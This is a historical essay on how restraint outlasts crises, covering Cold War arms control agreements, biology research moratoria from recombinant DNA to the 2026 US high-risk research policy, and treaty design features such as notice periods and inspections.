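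In October 1962 the Americans found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned Kennedy that if they both kept pulling on the rope, they would tighten "the knot of war" until neither could untie it (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Two days later he agreed to withdraw the missiles. His letter that day, which the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* quotes, also proposed further talks on banning nuclear weapons and on general disarmament. Kennedy replied at once that they should give priority to a ban on nuclear tests and to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons.

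Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wrote in *Forty Years After 13 Days* that for many years he had thought the crisis was a model of good management. After a conference on it in 2002, he summed up the lesson as "We're damn lucky to be here."

### The hotline

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy's cable with the translation is marked 7 p.m. The next message might have needed a faster answer, and on 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals for emergencies. PNND, a network of legislators who favour nuclear disarmament, traces the idea to 1954 and says the crisis finally prompted the agreement. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step". The agreement cost little and required neither side to give up weapons.

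### Why the test ban left out underground tests

People feared nuclear testing before the crisis. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded over the Pacific with almost twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on a ban began the next year. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated.

This moratorium rested only on public statements. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, President Dwight Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. The Soviet government warned in 1961 that French tests might force it to test again. It resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Berlin crisis helped end the moratorium,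 although the Cuban missile crisis later helped produce a test ban treaty.

The hardest problem was underground testing. According to the American arms control agency's account in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), seismic signals alone could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union claimed that each side's own instruments were enough. The Americans usually demanded 20 inspections a year, or one for every five unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That implies about 100 such tremors a year.

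Suppose a government hides five tests among those 100 tremors, inspectors choose sites at random, and an inspection always recognises a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 3 | 14% |

The table shows why the number of inspections mattered, although inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do better. The Americans lowered their demand to between eight and ten inspections, and eventually to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. He seems to have believed that an American negotiator had already suggested two to four, but Kennedy (1963) denied this in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*.

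Khrushchev also had a reason to refuse more inspections. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Stalin's officials had raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. McNamara accepted that a treaty with few inspections carried some risk but thought having no treaty was riskier.

In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators then wrote a treaty in only ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides thought their existing instruments could detect cheating. It allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris left the country. The treaty had no end date. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after the military chiefs had obtained assurances about continued testing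 and better monitoring.

The crisis was only one reason for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Americans had proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting the idea until late spring 1963. China also gave both governments a reason to sign, though they didn't agree that it was a common enemy. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on China to give up its nuclear programme, and his envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing. But when Harriman raised the danger of a nuclear-armed China, Khrushchev replied that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had the bomb.

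### A race on other terms

The same crisis strengthened the Soviet case for a larger arsenal. In October 1962 the Soviet Union had only about 20 of its new R-16 intercontinental missiles in place, according to *Cuban missile crisis*, a history of the Soviet programme. In *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from his memoirs in Time, the defector Arkady Shevchenko recalls that whenever anyone questioned the expense of more missiles, someone would ask, "Remember Cuba?" By 1972 the Soviet Union had, or was building, about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles, compared with 1,054 American ones.

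Shevchenko adds that Soviet commanders had already wanted to match the United States before the crisis, so the crisis probably settled the argument in their favor rather than starting it. He was writing for Western readers after defecting. Still, his account makes sense of the two responses together, since a ban on atmospheric tests left in place the weakness that had embarrassed Moscow, and building more missiles corrected it.

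Some restraint may have depended on the Soviet build-up. Soviet leaders had little reason to freeze missile numbers while they were far behind the United States. Talks on a freeze began in 1969, seven years after the crisis, when the two arsenals were closer in size. The growth of the Soviet arsenal therefore explains the timing of those talks better than fear from the crisis does.

The two governments agreed more easily on limiting other countries' nuclear weapons than their own. In August 1962, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that both would be "better off" if no other country developed nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbade countries without such weapons to make or acquire them. According to St. Louis Public Radio (2013), the test ban helped lead to this treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join, objecting that it did not limit the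 countries that already had the bomb.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty kept each side almost undefended against missiles. Each side had reason to fear the other's defences, because a government with good ones might hope to strike first and then shoot down the weakened retaliation. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It did not limit warheads, which mattered because both countries were learning to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target.

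Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo.

1. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 800 silos. It has nothing left, and the victim still has 200 missiles.
2. With four warheads on each missile, the attacker fires 500 missiles and aims two warheads at each silo. A silo now survives only 4% of the time, so the victim has about 40 missiles and the attacker still has 500.

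The number of launchers is the same in both cases, but a surprise attack looks much more attractive in the second. Better accuracy has a similar effect because it makes each warhead more likely to destroy its target. In reality, both countries also had nuclear-armed submarines, which an attacker could not easily find, so neither could disarm the other. The new warheads still made each side suspicious of the other's plans. *The New Balance in Asia* notes that Richard Nixon had been determined not to open the talks on terms that would prevent the United States from building such missiles.

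### Why détente unravelled

Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, reached its height in 1972. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had worked on the SALT negotiations, blamed its failure mainly on the two governments' different ideas of what it meant. *From Cold War to détente, 1962–79* makes the related point that they never agreed on how each should behave in the Third World, the poorer countries outside the two blocs. Each had promised in 1972 not to seek advantages at the other's expense, but satellites could not monitor compliance with that promise.

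Moscow supported armed movements and governments in Angola, Ethiopia and Yemen. American officials had expected arms agreements and trade to encourage Soviet restraint abroad, but McCauley argues in *Cold War II 1979–1985* that this "linkage" had already failed by the mid-1970s. Linkage also meant that any quarrel in Africa could now damage the missile talks.

President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a region that Ethiopia and Somalia fought over in 1977 and 1978. *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980* (Savranskaya and Byrne, 2012) draws on declassified documents and a 1995 conference of former officials from both sides, and finds no Soviet master plan. Moscow often acted reluctantly, sometimes following Cuba's lead, and worried about losing its standing among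 revolutionaries to China. Brzezinski saw a plan and wanted to punish Moscow for it, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep African conflicts separate from arms control.

American politics made compromise harder. Nixon, détente's chief American architect, resigned over Watergate in 1974. Critics attacked Soviet treatment of dissidents and Moscow's conduct abroad. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* notes that Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, publicly gave up the word "détente" but kept negotiating over missiles. In 1979, months after Carter sent a second treaty, SALT II, to the Senate, a dispute broke out over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The Soviet foreign ministry believed Carter had exaggerated the issue to embarrass Cuba.

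Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on SALT II. The invasion was probably the last of several causes of the delay. *Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979* points out that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had only briefly delayed the arms talks. Afghanistan, unlike Czechoslovakia, lay outside the Soviet bloc, and Carter feared that the Persian Gulf would be next. He also had far too little support at home to keep dealing with Moscow.

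It is hard to show that fading fear of nuclear war caused any of this. The arsenals were larger than in 1962, and both governments knew it. But no confrontation since Cuba had come as close to war, so leaders may have found it easier to treat an arms treaty as a reward they could withhold.

### Keeping a treaty that never took effect

Neither country ratified SALT II, yet both largely kept to its limits until 1986. Ronald Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but once in office he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Reagan explained in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986) that he wanted to create a favourable atmosphere for talks on deeper cuts.

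The limits held for so long partly because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite and respond to violations. The United States dismantled old missile submarines as it fitted cruise missiles to its bombers. The Soviet Union also dismantled weapons, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* judged that both countries would probably have deployed more without the agreements. But the ceilings were high enough that American forces were already below SALT II's limits when Carter signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*.

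On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the SALT II limits. A later directive, the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, gives continued Soviet violations as his main reason. That autumn the air force put its 131st cruise-missile bomber into service, which broke the combined ceiling of 1,320 for cruise-missile bombers and missiles with several warheads, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported. To stay within the ceiling, the United States would have had to scrap older weapons for every new bomber. The treaty would also have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. Soviet violations may have been Reagan's real grievance, but by 1986 the limits also constrained the United States more than they had in 1979.

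### Which agreements outlived détente

| Agreement | How long it lasted | Cost to the superpowers | Effect on the balance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Beyond the Cold War | Almost none | None |
| Test ban, 1963 | Beyond the Cold War | Testing moved underground | Small |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Beyond the Cold War | Small, since it mainly limited others | Small |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Until the American withdrawal in 2002 | Giving up defences that worked poorly | Large if defences had improved |
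| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Expired in 1977; both observed it until 1986 | Grew as new weapons arrived | Moderate |
| SALT II, 1979 | Never in force; both largely observed it until 1986 | Grew as new weapons arrived | Moderate |

The agreements that outlived détente mostly required little sacrifice and did little to change the balance between the superpowers. Ease of verification explains less about why they lasted, because satellites could monitor SALT II as well as the ABM Treaty. Verification mattered more in 1963, when it determined which nuclear tests the test ban covered.

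The test ban survived breaches that might have destroyed a treaty with more at stake. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders. In January 1965 the Americans collected debris from a Soviet test, but the Soviet ambassador denied that any had left the country. In December 1970 an American test sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected particles from it. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, found that the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicise such leaks, which were embarrassing but gave neither side a military lead. Extra missiles might have given one, and alleged breaches of SALT II were treated very differently. Reagan sent Congress three detailed reports on Soviet violations.

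The record of the 1963 test ban treaty supports the objection that only unimportant agreements lasted. Underground testing increased after 1963, according to EBSCO, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both sides develop new weapons by making such tests routine. Governments sign agreements they expect to be able to keep, so it is not surprising that agreements that demand little survive.

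However, the objection is based only on the treaty's effect on the balance between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests before signing the treaty. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The ban ended most of that contamination, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

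The test ban treaty's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is less certain. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty slowed the spread by making tests much more expensive. But American intelligence analysts concluded in 1964 that the cost of testing underground would not deter a country that wanted the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did more. Kennedy had feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and the real number stayed far lower, though American and Soviet protection of their allies must explain some of the difference.

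The objection fits the ABM Treaty less well, since the treaty limited a weapon both sides had wanted. It lasted because neither side had a defence worth building at the time. It came under strain in the 1980s from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles with new technology. An agreement may therefore matter most when it forbids something that does not yet work, though it can become harder to keep later.

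### The scare of 1983 and the treaty of 1987

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), the CIA's leaders dismissed these fears as propaganda for more than a year, but Reagan took them seriously, and the episode had good consequences. If so, it would suggest that a new scare can restore lapsed restraint.

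Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) relies on a report by the president's intelligence advisers, who thought the exercise may have put relations "on a hair trigger". An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, is more sceptical. It notes that Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw too little evidence at the time to raise the alert. He changed his mind years later because of Gordievsky's report, not because of new information about Soviet forces.

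The events that followed don't clearly show that the scare led to arms control either. That same month, the Soviet delegation walked out of talks on medium-range missiles because the first new American missiles were arriving in Europe. The two governments improved the hotline in July 1984, but the missile talks did not resume until March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Reagan gave up the SALT II limits a year later, so fear had not made him keep every arms limit.

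Gorbachev also wanted arms control because, according to a Hoover Institution study, the arms race had become an intolerable burden on his country. In 1986 he still made missile cuts conditional on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative. He dropped that condition for medium-range missiles early in 1987, and he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. The treaty abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles, requiring the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 and the United States 846. The Soviet government also accepted the kind of on-site inspection that Khrushchev had refused to expand in 1963.

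## A danger judged smaller on a second look: moratoria in biology

Washington and Moscow had a fair idea of what nuclear weapons could do when they agreed to limit them. Biologists have several times halted research without knowing whether it was dangerous, and then had to decide when to resume. Their fear may fade because they have learned that the danger is smaller than they thought, or only because they have stopped thinking about it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

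### Telling learning from forgetting

Years without an accident are evidence of safety only if a danger could have become visible in that time. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new technique is dangerous, and that if it is, ordinary use would cause a visible accident in one year out of five. If five years pass without an accident, how much this should reassure anyone depends on how much the technique was used during those years.

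| What people did | Chance that the technique is dangerous, given that nothing went wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody used it for five years | 50% |
| Laboratories used it for five years with precautions that stop nine accidents in ten | 47% |
| Laboratories used it freely for five years | 25% |
| Scientists ran one test that would reveal a real danger nine times in ten | 9% |

A complete halt teaches nothing, because there would have been no accident either way. Strict precautions hide a danger almost as well.

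To judge why a rule was relaxed, one can therefore ask whether anyone ran an experiment that could have shown the danger was serious. It also matters who judged the results, since researchers who want to resume their work have a reason to be reassured. People who have learned that a danger is smaller can usually say which part of it has gone and tend to replace the old rules with narrower ones, while people who have forgotten it are more likely to let the rules lapse or keep them on paper without applying them. These signs are not conclusive, because a review can be a formality.

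### The halt on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the biochemist Paul Berg planned experiments with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in both laboratories and human intestines. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiments.

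Others went ahead with related work, and in July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join the genes of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked for an international meeting, and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

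The National Library of Medicine calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Time's *Doomsday* describes an earlier attempt at self-policing in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic research that might help Germany, but a French team published anyway. The biologists asked for less, since their halt covered only two types of experiment and lasted seven months.

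In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most of the scientists wanted to resume the paused experiments under strict rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted the principles that every experiment should have containment built into its design and that the containment should match the estimated risk.

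The NIH issued guidelines based on these principles in the summer of 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. They also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Because the rules had levels, officials who came to think an experiment was safer could move it down a level without reopening the question of whether to allow the research.

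Some people did not trust the scientists to police themselves. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) notes that on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. Legislators in Washington and several states also proposed controls, but none became law.

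### Why the rules loosened

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put genes from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. They published these results in 1979, a few months after the NIH first made major revisions to the guidelines, so their publication cannot have prompted the changes, though officials probably knew of the findings earlier.

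Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" because they limited experiments so severely. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, writes in the memoir's foreword that the 1976 guidelines allowed amendments but set out no clear process for making them, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, thought the rules were loosening too slowly.

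Laboratories were also racing one another. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to copy the rat gene for insulin, used materials the NIH had not yet certified, and said it then destroyed the results and started again. The next year a Harvard group took its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory because it needed P4 conditions. Genentech, which Herbert Boyer had co-founded in 1976, two years after signing the appeal, won the race. It used chemically synthesised DNA, which the guidelines did not cover. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces the tension between safety and commerce back to the earliest cloning experiments, which alarmed some scientists and attracted others to business.

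The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial interests and fear of foreign competition drove much of the loosening. Walters notes that the industrialised countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. The timing fits either explanation, since governments read the same studies and also feared losing a new industry to one another.

Pressure probably affected the speed of the rule changes more than their direction. In late 1978 the NIH added members with a wider range of views to the advisory committee, so most of the loosening had more independent reviewers than the original rules had. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. By about 1982 most of the remaining oversight had passed to committees at the institutions doing the research.

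Decades of widespread use have given better evidence than anyone had in 1978. Walters concludes that recombinant DNA research posed no unique dangers, and that the caution was prudent given what scientists knew and delayed the research by two or three years at most. But he had helped to run the system, and the National Library of Medicine, which takes a similarly favourable view, is part of the NIH. Berg was less sure in March 1977, when the journalist Jim Lehrer asked whether he had made the right decision. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

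The guidelines still exist in revised form. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters pathogens in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Defenders hope it will help predict how viruses evolve and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape or that someone could misuse the results.

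In 2011 the public learned that Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. After an outcry, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work in January 2012. They did not end it until January 2013, when they said that they had explained the benefits and that governments had had time to review their rules. Researchers who depended on American government money had to wait a little longer because the government was still finishing its conditions for funding. Nobody had shown during the pause that an escape was less likely than critics feared.

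A new scare came in 2014, when dozens of workers at an American government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found old vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had money to pause voluntarily. An outside advisory board then reviewed the question using a long study of risks and benefits. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the funding pause, and a committee in the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before they could receive money.

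The independent review produced a judgement about which projects needed watching but little new evidence about how often accidents happen, so there was less learning than the replacement of the pause with a new process might suggest. In its first several years the committee reviewed only three projects and approved bird flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. Few proposals may have been dangerous enough to need review, but critics suspected that the definition of what needed review was too narrow and that the funding agencies sent too few proposals on.

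The danger is also harder to measure here than it was with recombinant DNA. Scientists could test whether weakened bacteria survived or infected mice, but they cannot safely test whether an enhanced virus would escape and start a pandemic. Suppose that, if the research is dangerous, it causes a pandemic once in 1,000 years. Someone who thought it 50% likely to be dangerous should then lower that estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point after ten years without a pandemic. Records of smaller laboratory accidents are more informative, but people still have to guess how often a small accident would become a large one.

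### The return of the halt in 2025

In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy covering two kinds of risky research that it had previously handled separately, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It gave officials 120 days to write one, but they took more than 14 months.

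The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that seeks or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if it could also seriously harm society. A single outside body must review borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. In July 2026 the NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged would stay paused until the review body and detailed guidance were in place, which were due in October and November.

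Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the government has banned the kind of work its committee had approved a few years earlier. The COVID-19 pandemic had happened in the meantime, and Trump's order said it had revealed the risk of such practices. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. The pandemic showed how much damage a new virus can do, but unless the virus did escape from a laboratory, the pandemic showed little about how likely an escape is. Officials' sense of the danger seems to have risen and fallen mostly with recent events, more because they forgot and remembered it than because they learned about it.

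ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objected that the new categories were so broad that shutting down the work they covered would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research.

### Who was bound, and who could break away

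| Halt | Who was bound | Who could carry on | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists everywhere, by consent only | Any laboratory that ignored the appeal | Containment rules tied to NIH funding |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | The 39 researchers who signed | Anyone else | Conditions set by national governments |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | Researchers seeking new federal money for certain work on three kinds of virus | Privately funded and foreign laboratories | Review by a government committee |
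| Suspension from 2025 | Researchers with federal money | Privately funded laboratories and foreign ones without American money | A funding ban, with outside review of borderline projects |

The American funding rules all left a gap for private research. The 2026 policy says that stopping dangerous work at every American institution would need new legislation. In the meantime, institutions that receive federal money must report such research even when someone else pays for it.

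Like rival states, rival laboratories lose ground if they stop while others continue. A scientist who finishes second may get no credit, and a company may lose a patent. The biologists' halts were also hard to verify, as arms control is, because nobody could watch every laboratory.

But the biologists had an enforcer, because most of the money for American recombinant DNA research came from two federal agencies, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat patients in Israel and Italy with the technique. Although he was working abroad, he still depended on American grants, and the NIH penalised him. In the repeated game, such a penalty lowers the payoff from defecting. The United States and China have no shared funding agency that can cut off whichever one cheats.

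It also helped that the scientists belonged to one profession, in which people gain credit by publishing. Anyone who secretly broke the moratorium could not have published the results without admitting the breach. A state, by contrast, can benefit from a secret weapon, and a company from a secret process. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly nevertheless voluntarily submitted plans to the NIH committee, perhaps because its approval reassured the public.

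*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later, in March 1975. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it for years. The scientists had an easier task than the states, because they were giving up a few experiments for a few months and none of them feared that a rival's discovery would destroy their laboratory.

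This may also explain why the biologists' halts tended to last longer than planned, although the theory of unravelling predicts that they would collapse early. The 60-day pause lasted a year, and the 120-day deadline stretched past 400 days. Researchers who wanted to restart usually needed money or approval from officials, who had little to lose by waiting. Governments in an arms race can restart on their own, and each may fear that waiting will give the other a lead.

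## Treaty terms that help restraint outlast a crisis

A government can resume an arms race without anyone's permission, so only its own interests or the treaty it signed can hold it back. Governments often write such treaties while a danger is vivid, and their successors inherit the terms on how long the treaty lasts, how a member may leave, who checks compliance and how the limits can change.

### Fixed terms and review conferences

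A treaty with a fixed term ends on a set date unless its members extend it. Governments find it easier to sign for ten years than indefinitely, and they must decide whether to renew when the term ends. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on treaty design, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports that the typical agreement in a random sample has an end date, as do more than 80% of economic agreements.

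The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Ending it was not an option under the text. When they met in New York in 1995, the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the nuclear powers wanted an indefinite treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons used the deadline to bargain. They accepted indefinite extension without a vote, and in return won a promise of a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and stronger reviews of members' compliance.

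They could use that leverage only once. The test ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still hold a review conference every five years, where governments have to defend their records in front of the others, but the treaty continues whatever the conference decides. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed statement.

### Notice periods and "supreme interests"

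A notice period is the time between announcing an exit and being free of the treaty, during which the other members can respond. In the repeated game, after the threat has receded, a partner that defects by surprise gets 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards. A partner that gives a year's notice gets the usual 3 during that year, because both are still cooperating, and then 1 a year. Leaving openly therefore never yields more than staying, however impatient the partner is, unless it can use the notice period to prepare a lead.

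The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows both the value and the limits of requiring notice before withdrawal. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the size and total tonnage of their battleships until at least the end of 1936. Any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, without having to give a reason (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Japan resented its limit, which was three-fifths of the American and British ones, and gave notice in December 1934. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day without the treaty. Japan began the *Yamato*, almost twice the old maximum size, that November. The notice did not save the limits, but it gave Britain time to prepare. However, Japan had designed the *Yamato* during those two years and kept its size secret.

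Some treaties also set a waiting period during which no member may give notice of withdrawal. Huikuri (2023) uses the Paris Agreement on climate change as an example. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but members could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year to leave. The exit took effect in November 2020, a day after the presidential election that Trump lost, and the country rejoined within months under his successor. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the waiting period had expired and he needed to give only the year's notice. The first delay did more to preserve membership than to restrain emissions, since the agreement does not oblige members to meet their targets.

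Arms control treaties usually let a member leave only if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. The legal scholar Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that such treaties generally let the departing government judge whether this condition has been met. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. George W. Bush said that the treaty stopped his government from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". He also argued that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse, so Washington treated the receding of the original danger as a reason to drop the restraint. Russia called the decision a mistake and dropped the unfulfilled START II treaty the day after the American exit, but it also signed a new agreement on cutting warheads.

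North Korea is an example of a member ignoring a treaty's terms. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, during a dispute with inspectors, and suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it claimed that only that one day of notice remained and declared that it was leaving at once. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that, under international law, an exit that breaks a treaty's conditions has no effect, so the state remains a member and may be in breach. Many governments take this view of North Korea, but the treaty did not stop it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

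The treaty specifies no punishment. Koremenos (2014) contrasts it with the coffee agreements of the 1960s, which described punishments in great detail, and argues that governments sometimes leave them out on purpose. In this case, the UN imposed sanctions from outside the treaty. No other member has left, so one breach did not cause the treaty to collapse.

### Inspections and standing bodies

Unlike notice, inspection discourages secret cheating, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from a breach. Suppose inspectors sometimes catch a breach early enough for the other side to respond at once, and the cheat then gets 1 in the first year instead of 5. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to strike. The table accounts for this risk by lowering each partner's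 yearly payoff for as long as inspections continue.

| Chance of catching a breach in time | Yearly cost of exposure | Cooperating is worth | A breach is worth, first year | Lowest w that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

In the third row, inspection makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the last row, a partner no longer gains from a breach, but each would get more (1 a year) with no agreement.

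Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq got rid of most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing UN inspectors, and Saddam Hussein had reason to fear what else they might learn. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Stalin and Khrushchev had also worried about exposure. But fear of exposure explains why agreements are rare better than why existing ones end, because governments that sign have already decided they can bear it. Careful rules can also reduce exposure. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

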